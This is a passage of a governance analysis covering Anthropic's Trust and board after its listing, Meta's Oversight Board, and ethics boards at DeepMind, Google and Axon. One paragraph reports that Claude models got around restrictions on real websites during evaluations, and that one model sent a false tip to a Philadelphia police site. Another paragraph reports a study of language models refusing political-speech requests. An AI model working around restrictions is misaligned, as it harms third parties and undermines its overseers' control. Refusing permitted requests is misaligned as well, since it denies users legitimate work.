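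### When most of the founders have left

The founders' 50.1% share of the general vote ends if Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining members controls that share, so if four founders left, two of the other three could cast it.

Once the share is gone, the Class A holders will presumably elect the directors the Trust does not choose. The board will then split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If each group contained one of the three seats open to investors, a dissatisfied fund would need three annual elections to win them all, and would still face a majority chosen by the Trust. Large US companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders, an effect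 Anthropic apparently wants.

The Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In any case, the trustees will then be in a stronger position than they are now, because nobody else will hold a fixed majority of the general vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its share. It says in the filing that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but those rules are weak protection on their own because they leave directors so much discretion.

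### The board's committees

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both were elected by the Trust, and neither works for the company. Any action the committee took on a dangerous model would therefore come from directors the Trust elected, though not from the trustees. Like any board committee, it depends on the full board for its authority unless the charter protects it. OpenAI's equivalent committee is backed by a contract and by commitments to two states.

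The nominating and governance committee is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has that power, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee.

The trustees have to notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee, so one of the managers whom the Trust's directors oversee will learn in advance who might join the Trust and have a chance to object. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, so this can happen often.

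### The Trust in the year's disputes

Anthropic designed the Trust for moments when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond the company, and it faced several such moments in 2026. The trustees are known only to have appointed directors and new trustees that year, and to have commented on Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*.

Anthropic's costliest dispute was with the US government, over the limits the company set on military use of its models. In the first half of 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two laws meant to keep risky suppliers out of government supply chains, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic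 IPO Preview*.

Anthropic kept to a position that put government business at risk, which is the kind of sacrifice the Trust exists to make possible. Richard Fontaine, one of the trustees, had spent his career in national security and was well placed to advise on this position. Neither the Trust nor its directors are publicly known to have shaped the position or voted on it. The trustees may have helped privately, but it is just as possible that the managers chose this course themselves and the Trust only refrained from interfering.

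The trustees have a more definite role in the company's safety policy. The board must consult the Trust before approving changes to the policy, and the trustees receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. The board doesn't have to follow the Trust's advice, so the Trust's influence over the final text depends on the directors it elected. They had a majority only from 14 April until Kreps resigned in May. Any change the board made to the policy earlier in the year, or between his resignation and early October, needed either the vote of at least one director the Trust had not elected or the chief executive's casting vote.

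Anthropic also temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during the year. Receiving a report before a model's release does not give the trustees a right to stop the release or order a withdrawal afterwards. They would have to persuade the managers, or persuade directors to overrule the managers. Neither the trustees nor the Trust's directors are known to have had a part in withdrawing or restoring these models.

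On 9 October Anthropic disclosed, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

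The company announced the suspension as its own decision. It is not public whether the safety and risk committee asked for it, or when the trustees first heard of the incidents. The delay in the Philadelphia case shows that a right to information can do little by itself. The company did not notice the tip for two months, so the trustees could not have asked about it during that time. The Trust was also short of people when Anthropic made the disclosure, with apparently only three of its five trustees in office and one of its four board seats empty.

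The Trust may still have been active in private. Anthropic says in its registration statement that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so most of what they do would be private advice or conversations with directors. If they had objected strongly to something and won, the public might never have heard of it. But there is no known case in 2026 of the trustees or their directors making Anthropic do something that its managers opposed, whereas OpenAI's committee made at least two formal requests for delay, according to sworn testimony.

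### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work on a company's premises or systems and test its models as it develops them. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a commitment by Anthropic to accept such evaluators whatever its competitors do. He adds that Anthropic would take the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry did.

Anthropic's share structure gives these evaluators neither a vote nor a board seat, so what they may see and whether they may stop anything depend on their agreements with the company and on its own policies. An agreement might let evaluators test a model before employees start using it, read the logs of incidents such as the one in Philadelphia, or delay a release until someone answers their objections. A promise to give evaluators access includes none of these rights unless the company writes them down.

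Who receives the evaluators' findings also matters. If they report only to managers, a worrying result can go no further than them. If they also report to the safety and risk committee, the Trust's directors could act on the result, and the trustees could ask for the same material under their right to request information. That would give the trustees a source of technical advice other than the company's managers.

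### Two readings of the listing

Anthropic's supporters can point out that newly listed companies usually come under pressure to raise profits every quarter, and that Anthropic has made itself unusually resistant to that pressure. If an ordinary listed company delayed a profitable product for safety reasons, angry investors could vote out the board or sell to a hostile bidder. Anthropic's investors can do neither without the founders or the Trust. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from such pressure.

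Investors' votes are only one source of commercial pressure. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and other infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. Google can make some of its funding conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Broadcom lends Anthropic money for chip rent at 9% interest, rising to 13% if things go wrong. A director who votes to hold back a model for six months has to consider how the company will pay for the computers it has already ordered. Zinner notes that suppliers may have these rights without having used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, which should make a delay easier to afford.

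The listing also weakened directors' legal protection in one respect, by lowering the stake that stockholders need to sue over the balance between profit and the public benefit. At $83 a share, the old threshold of 2% of Anthropic would cost around $28 billion. Now $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares, is enough. Investors could bring such a case if they thought Anthropic was neglecting either safety or profit. They would probably lose either way, because the law leaves directors so much freedom.

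Critics see the listing mainly as a gain for the founders. Kahn reports the complaint that the founders' extra votes, together with the Trust, leave public shareholders little say over strategy. That is true, though founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. People who care about the mission worry instead that the founders gained their power at the expense of the Trust.

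The founders took most of their new power from investors. They now control the third board seat outside the Trust's majority, every shareholder proposal, and the stockholders' half of the approval for any charter amendment. The trustees had held none of those powers. They still elect four directors, and their share of control will outlast the founders'. Zinner judges that the listing added to the founders' votes without replacing the Trust's majority on the board.

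The override is the exception, and a serious one. It used to require either 85% of the voting stock or the agreement of the founders and two separate groups of investors. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders now need only the agreement of their own employees. Dario Amodei and his colleagues would want to use the override if the trustees wanted to dismiss him or to stop a model that he wanted to release. In the filing, Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may well be true, but the Trust is supposed to be a safeguard in case it is not.

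## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post it has deleted or to delete one it has left up. It does not choose anyone at Meta, whereas OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust choose directors, who make the decisions. Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once said that Facebook should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety" by itself, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

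The board had 21 members in January 2025, mostly specialists in free speech and human rights. It is separate from Meta's board of directors and has no power over it. Unlike Facebook's old user votes or Meta's later community forums, it settles disputes about particular posts.

### The trust and the members

Meta funds the board through a trust. The trust owns a company that employs the staff, signs contracts with the board members and pays them. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta's grants to the trust are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to give more.

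Meta selects all the trustees, who consist of three to six individuals and one corporate trustee. In the early years, the corporate trustee was Brown Brothers Harriman, according to Lawfare. Trustees may not interfere in cases, but the individual trustees manage the trust's company. In that role, they appoint the board's members and, with its co-chairs, approve its budget.

Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members jointly with them. Today a committee of members proposes candidates and the whole board votes on them. The individual trustees, acting as managers, then have 30 days to appoint or reject each candidate. Members serve three-year terms, for a maximum of nine years.

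Members are hard to remove. The managers can dismiss a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a ruling on content. They also need the consent of the individual trustees, but this is a weak check because the managers and the trustees are the same people. Members' pay does not depend on how they rule. Meta therefore influences the board mainly by choosing the trustees and deciding how much funding to give them.

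### How a case reaches the board

When Facebook deletes a post, the user who posted it can appeal to Meta. If Meta rejects the appeal and the post is eligible, Meta gives the user a reference number, and the user has 15 days to take the case to the board. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can do the same.

A committee of members then has up to 90 days to decide whether to take the case. If it does, a panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, aims to rule within 90 days of the case's announcement. The rest of the board can vote by majority to send a draft ruling to a new panel. Meta has seven days to carry out the final ruling, so the photograph might reappear about six months after her appeal, long after the protest has ended.

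By April 2026 the board had published more than 200 decisions in just over five years, a tiny fraction of the millions of appeals it had received, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. If one is urgent, Meta can ask for an expedited ruling, which takes 30 days at most. When Meta admits a mistake after the board takes an interest in a case, the board may issue a shorter "summary decision". All these rulings are binding, but much of what the board produces is advice.

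| What the board issues | Must Meta comply? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An order to remove a post or allow it, with or without a warning screen | Yes, unless complying could break the law | 7 days |
| The same ruling applied to identical posts in a similar context | Only if Meta finds it technically and operationally feasible | "Promptly" |
| A recommendation to change a rule or how Meta enforces it | No, but it must reply publicly | 60 days for the reply |
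| A policy advisory opinion, which Meta can request on a wider question | No, but it must reply publicly | 60 days for the reply |

The Oversight Board's charter (2023), its founding document, lists these powers and rules out any others. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board. Under the bylaws, however, Meta can change the rules on how users submit cases if the individual managers consent. It must consult the board first but does not need its vote.

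Meta also controls much of the information the board receives. It must supply what the board reasonably needs, but it can refuse a request if it judges the information unnecessary, legally privileged, technically hard to provide or too sensitive.

Nobody outside the arrangement has an obvious way to enforce a ruling. The charter gives a user who wins a case no right to sue if Meta ignores the decision. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, concludes that the board's decisions "technically bind no one". Meta has promised in writing to obey them, but the main deterrent to breaking that promise is public embarrassment.

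### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The success rate depends on what is counted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts it at 80%, but that includes recommendations that Meta has only promised to assess for feasibility. The board prefers 75%, the share that led Meta to agree to at least some change. The Oversight Board's homepage (2024) lists 60% of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress", apparently an older count.

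An appendix from Meta tracks 89 recommendations in the second half of 2025. Of these, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress and 17 were "long term". Meta planned no further updates on the other two. The list omits most of the 326 recommendations, presumably because Meta had closed them earlier, so it does not give an overall completion rate. But it shows how much unfinished work the larger percentages can include.

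These headline figures do not include the number of rulings that reversed Meta's decisions. That number would be a poor guide to Meta's usual accuracy, because the board picks difficult cases and every summary decision starts with a mistake that Meta has already admitted.

### Donald Trump's suspension, 2021

Facebook suspended Donald Trump on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then asked the Oversight Board to review its decision. The board ruled on 5 May. It agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules by praising the rioters but, according to its later summary of the case, found that those rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension. It gave Facebook six months to decide on a proper penalty.

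Facebook answered the board within a month, though some people who knew Zuckerberg had expected him to stall. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a Vanity Fair article in which one of them predicted that Facebook would "run out the clock". The company set Trump's suspension at two years, counted from January 2021, and published rules for penalising public figures during civil unrest. It let him back in early 2023.

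Facebook obeyed the ruling in the board's most politically sensitive case and replaced an open-ended punishment with a rule. But the board had left the hardest choice to the company. Facebook could have banned Trump permanently or for a fixed period and still complied, as long as the penalty followed its own rules.

The board also had no way to compel Facebook to answer its questions. It asked 46, and Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about Facebook's own part in the events, specifically whether the design of its news feed had given Trump's posts a wider audience.

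### Hun Sen's video, 2023

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a speech on Facebook in which he threatened to have his opponents beaten. Meta concluded that the video broke its rules on inciting violence but left it up as newsworthy. On 29 June the board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months.

Meta removed the video. Cambodia then held a general election. About two months after removing the video, Meta declined to suspend the accounts, saying that doing so would not fit its normal enforcement rules.

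Meta could choose whether to suspend Hun Sen because the charter does not let the board order a suspension. In Trump's case, the company had already imposed a suspension and asked the board to review it. Meta had not suspended Hun Sen, so the board could only order it to delete the video. By then the video had been online for more than five months, and deleting it did little for the people it threatened. A suspension before the election would have deprived Hun Sen of one of his main ways of reaching voters.

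Meta's refusal was defensible, because a company should probably suspend heads of government only under rules it has already published. But Meta also had a practical reason to refuse. Cambodia's government had reacted to the ruling by barring board members from the country. A suspension would have harmed Meta more than losing one old video, and Meta could decline the suspension but not the video's removal.

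### New rules in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations checked posts for accuracy. It would rely instead on Community Notes, which users write. Meta also loosened its hate-speech rules. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), it lifted restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill or women "household objects or property". It also stopped scanning for less severe violations and focused its automated systems on material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

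Meta had sometimes asked the board about major policy changes, but this time it did not. The board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*.

The board could do little to stop Meta from dropping prohibitions or ending its fact-checking programme. It judges posts by Meta's own policies and values, so when Meta deletes a prohibition, the board usually loses its basis for ordering such posts removed. It had even less power over fact-checking. The bylaws mention fact-checkers' ratings only as something users may be able to appeal in future, and an appeal over a single rating would not have let the board save the programme.

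That left the board with the cases it already had and the advice it could attach to them. In April 2025 it issued rulings on hate speech and 17 recommendations about the new policies. It let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but required it to remove posts containing racist slurs, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes as Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*. It also asked Meta to assess whether Community Notes worked and to report every six months. A Meta spokesperson welcomed the rulings that left posts up or restored them but did not comment on those that called for removal.

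Later in 2025, Meta asked the board what factors to consider when expanding Community Notes to other countries. It did not ask whether it should have ended fact-checking. But in March 2026, according to CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), the board criticised the expansion and suggested that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checking.

By September, Meta was testing Community Notes in Latin America. Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board publicly asked Meta not to use them as a replacement for fact-checking there. Meta had not yet rejected this advice, since it was only testing the notes, but the board was still only making requests twenty months after the original announcement.

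### From an edited Biden video to AI deepfakes

The board has had more success with Meta's rules on AI-generated posts. Its most influential case involved a fake video made without AI. In 2022 Joe Biden, then US president, voted alongside his adult granddaughter and put an "I Voted" sticker on her clothing. Someone edited the footage so that he seemed to touch her breast repeatedly, and a Facebook user posted it with a caption accusing him of paedophilia.

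Meta left the video up. Its rule on manipulated media covered only videos altered with AI to show people saying things they had not said. This video was altered with ordinary editing and showed an action. In February 2024 the board agreed that the rule did not apply, but called the rule itself "incoherent". It recommended that Meta cover audio as well as video, and actions as well as speech, however the fake was made. It also advised labelling fakes that broke no other rule instead of removing them.

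Two months later, Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated video, audio and images, and would stop removing content solely because it was fake. The binding part of the board's decision simply kept the video up, but the advice changed a policy that covers billions of users. Meta might eventually have rewritten the rule anyway as AI tools spread, but its announcement closely followed the board's advice.

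Later cases suggest that Meta often fails to apply the new policy. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. It showed her welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women", which she had never said. She and another person reported the video and then appealed, but no human at Meta looked at it either time. Meta examined the video only after the board took up the case, and decided that it broke no rule and needed no AI label.

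In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overturned that decision on 17 September 2026, ten months after the user posted the video. Most members found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of rape. A minority thought it was political speech attacking the councillor's supposed views. The majority also held that if the video had not been hate speech, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label, a stronger warning than Meta's ordinary one.

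On the same day, the board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner. The two decisions came with nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The board called Meta's approach "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). In June, it had overturned Meta's decision on a sexualised AI video on Instagram and asked the company to make such videos easier for ordinary people to report (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*).

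### No say over models or chatbots

These rulings concern AI-generated material that people have posted. The board has no power over Meta's AI models. The bylaws define content as material that users create on Facebook or Instagram, and they exclude private messages and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger. If someone used Meta's own image generator to make a deepfake and then posted it, the board could order Meta to delete the post but not to change the generator. Users also cannot appeal to the board about a private conversation with Meta's chatbot. Meta can choose whether to open new features to the board's review.

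For the Oversight Board's July 2026 study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten language models, one of them from Meta's Llama family, to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about places with restrictive laws. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply. They used only a few prompts, could not identify the cause, and warned against drawing conclusions about any particular model.

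For the board's study, researchers tested Meta's model and its competitors' models in the same way, through commercial services run by Google and Microsoft. Meta had no role in the study, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. That kept the research independent of Meta, which funds the board, but it also gave the board no inside information. The board gave Meta the same general advice as the other companies, and no company had to reply within 60 days.

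### Money and new work in 2026

Meta committed $130 million when it launched the board and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly in 2026 and had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Platformer's sources blamed shifting priorities and budget pressure, and there is no public evidence that Meta was punishing the board for its rulings. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company had committed funding through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". Engadget's source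 said that Meta had paid only half of the money for 2028.

On 28 May the board announced that Meta had added enough money to keep it running through 2028. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, also wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. The extra funding was $13 million, less than half of one year's minimum under the 2024 promise, according to a Platformer report cited in techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). The funding did not settle what would happen after 2028.

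The board's remit grew in one respect while its funding shrank. In late 2025 it took its first case about a disabled account. For most people, losing an account matters far more than losing one post, and users have long complained that Meta disables accounts without a proper explanation. The board's decision raised "serious questions" about whether Meta's process was fair, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

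The board also wants to work for AI companies. It began talks with Meta about this in autumn 2025, and some AI companies had privately shown interest, according to Engadget's source. None had publicly shown interest by July 2026. When Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in early 2026, the board published an analysis by one of its members, Suzanne Nossel, who argued that Claude needed the kind of oversight the board gives Meta. She denied that she was pitching the board's services to Anthropic. On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). That day it also announced research to guide the whole technology industry on using language models to moderate posts.

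Meta can block a formal arrangement with AI companies, because the board would need to change its governing documents and Meta must agree to the changes. Quartz (2026) noted that Meta had not agreed to any such change by May 2026. Meta had previously amended the documents when the trust funded a new organisation to settle disputes about online content in Europe. But AI companies are Meta's direct competitors, and Meta has a legitimate interest in protecting the confidential details that board members have spent years learning about how it works. Its veto also helps to keep the board dependent on its money.

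Even if Meta agreed, the board's methods would suit only some of an AI company's decisions. The board could hear appeals from users a chatbot company had banned, or decide whether a model should have refused a request. A process that takes six months and starts with a complaint would be much less useful for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

### What obedience has been worth

The best argument for the board is that Meta has done what it promised. Meta is not publicly known to have refused to carry out any binding ruling, even on Trump or a serving prime minister. The board's advice has also changed how the platforms work. After the board recommended clearer explanations for deleted posts, Meta improved its notices to users whose posts it had removed at a government's request. Turner reports that over one year the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

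Another change followed a January 2023 ruling on "marg bar Khamenei", a protest slogan about Iran's supreme leader that literally means "death to Khamenei" but that Iranians often use to mean "down with Khamenei". Instagram posts containing the phrase later rose by 29%, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a summary of the board's own report on the mr-branding blog. The figure is limited evidence of the ruling's effect because the board calculated it and the protests themselves could also have increased the number of posts.

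The members have also been willing to criticise the company that funds them. They issued some of their harshest judgments in September 2026, when no money had been promised beyond 2028. Just Security calls the board the only attempt so far at independent platform governance, but accepts that its creation by Meta is a flaw.

Critics reply that Meta obeys because obeying requires little of it. A ruling normally affects one post and perhaps its copies. Meta keeps the larger decisions, such as what the rules are, how the news feed ranks posts, how many human moderators to employ and which AI products to release. In Hun Sen's case, Meta carried out the order but rejected the more consequential advice. The Harvard article calls the board "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". In January 2025, Meta changed the rules that the board applies and did not consult the board.

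The critics are closer to the truth about Meta's main decisions, though both sides have a point. The board's advice works best when Meta has no strong reason to resist it, as with the labels for AI-generated material, and less well when following it would take sustained effort or let outsiders measure Meta's failures. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish figures showing how well it protected elections. In a statement on 20 October 2026, the board complained that Meta still had not published any (Oversight Board, 2026).

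The co-chairs were responding to two new mistakes. Before the US midterm elections, Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement. In Brazil, it had restricted the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The co-chairs thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught both errors. They had no pending case through which to order a remedy, so they issued a statement.

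## Ethics boards at DeepMind, Google and Axon

Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Most company ethics boards have no such promise. They can advise, and if the company ignores them, their members can complain in public or resign. Most members of the ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, did both in 2022. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind set up three other ethics or review bodies between 2014 and 2019. One of them may have had binding authority, but neither company has published the agreement that supposedly created it.

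### DeepMind's secret board

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build AGI. The price was $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article that relies mostly on anonymous interviews. Press reports said the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

Google and DeepMind acknowledged the board but would not say who sat on it. Accounts of its powers come only from unnamed sources. According to the same article, the founders and Google signed an agreement that would give the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, and the founders had seats on the board. On paper, that would be more power than Anthropic's Trust has, since the trustees have no direct say over any model. But the board would not have been made up only of outsiders, because the founders also ran the company.

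DeepMind has not announced that it has built AGI, so the agreement has not been publicly tested. The founders' later conduct suggests that they did not think it protected them enough. They spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, until Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the DeepMind leaders' proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

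DeepMind's founders had their best chance to secure independence before the sale, when they could still refuse Google's money. By 2021 Google owned DeepMind and was covering its large losses. Short of leaving, the founders had no obvious way to make Google agree to independence.

### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind was far more open about its health division, DeepMind Health, which it launched in February 2016. The division built Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients who may need urgent care. DeepMind also announced a panel of nine independent reviewers (listed in DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired the panel.

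DeepMind chose the reviewers but gave them a lot of freedom. They could "ask any questions, explore any areas, and reach their own conclusions", according to DeepMind's *Independent Reviewers* (2017). The head of the Royal Statistical Society noted approvingly that they had their own budget and signed no non-disclosure agreements (comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science). DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that the company had looked for people "who could be angry and critical" (Suleyman and King, 2017, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*).

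DeepMind's reviewers had better access than Meta's Oversight Board, whose questions Meta can decline to answer. But the reviewers could not stop a product or a contract, and DeepMind could close the panel.

The division's worst controversy began before the panel existed. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, agreed to share patient data with DeepMind for the app. Two years later, Britain's privacy regulator, a public authority with legal powers, found that the hospitals had illegally transferred millions of patients' records to the company, as BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) recounts.

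The reviewers were more useful on questions that no regulator was asking. They met four times a year. Their second report, in June 2018, examined how DeepMind Health planned to make money and how closely Alphabet controlled it (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). It urged the company to make its business model clear and proposed 12 principles of ethical behaviour for DeepMind Health and other health technology companies. It also linked to the company's agreements with four hospital groups so that readers could check the terms. DeepMind's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), praised the panel's "robust challenges".

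Five months after the report, DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, according to a note on the Royal Free London's website. The panel had just spent a year asking about DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet, but it had no vote when Alphabet changed that relationship. It closed without publishing a third report in which it could have assessed the move.

### Google's council of 2019

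On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would discuss hard questions that arose under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

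The council had no other written role. Google did not promise to consult it before launching a product, show it any particular information or respond to its advice. Four meetings would also have left little time for its list of subjects, which *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) describes as ranging from military uses of AI to AI's value for authoritarian states.

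Google cancelled the council after a dispute over its membership, before anyone could learn whether the company would take its advice. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within a week. On 1 April, thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying the council could not "function as we wanted" in "the current environment".

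Google had a reasonable case for political variety on a council meant to bring in different views. But the council had no powers, so it offered little beyond its members' reputations, and a seat on it looked like an endorsement by Google. The choice of members, which Google had made alone, was therefore unusually important.

The employees had no formal power either. They asked Google to remove one member, and it scrapped the whole council. The company promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions", which left it free to choose the outsiders and the subjects privately.

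### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's board lasted four years and had much more detailed rules. Axon, an Arizona company called Taser until 2017, makes stun guns and body cameras. It says more than 95% of US state and local police agencies use its technology. Axon set up the board in April 2018 to advise on AI products for police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

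At its first meeting, the board drew up six operating principles, which Axon published as its own commitments. The first committed Axon to letting the board discuss, before launch, any new police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks. Others obliged Axon to explain what its AI models were for, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. Axon's employees could take concerns to a board member who served as ombudsperson. The board reported that by 2019 Axon had answered every request for information. The principles did not set out what would happen if Axon broke one.

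Axon picked the first members, and the board later approved new ones. The board had eleven members in 2019, including computer scientists, lawyers, former police leaders and a community organiser. Each could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that ran the board's work. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

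Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which barred them from discussing a product only until Axon made it public. Some civil rights advocates refused to join, partly because of these agreements. In April 2018, about 40 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote to the board to argue that real-time face recognition on body cameras could never be ethical.

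In June 2019 Axon's ethics board said face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras. It advised Axon to wait at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for people of every race and gender. Axon agreed. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face-matching products on its body cameras "at this time", Complex reported.

The advice was easy for Axon to accept. Smith had already said in August 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough, according to Biometric Update, and Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* pointed out that legislators in California and Massachusetts were considering bills against the same technology. So Axon gave up little revenue, and some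 states might soon have forced it to do the same. The board's main achievement was to turn Smith's doubts into a public commitment, with published conditions that anyone could later compare with the company's conduct.

Members also believed they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media. That was probably a harder decision, because the tool already existed.

### The Taser drone

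Smith had imagined drones armed with Tasers in a 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. Axon later asked the board to study a cautious version called Project ION, in which police would use such a drone only where it might spare an officer from having to fire a gun.

The board spent more than a year on the Taser drone proposal. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* describes the discussions. Members quickly ruled out some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests, but took the central idea seriously. Police members described fatal shootings by officers that a drone might have prevented. But the board also had evidence that officers already misused ordinary Tasers, including on children and on people in handcuffs. The US has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies of very uneven quality, and Friedman said that some members could not trust all of them with the drone,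 however well Axon designed it. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot. It also set out the controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway.

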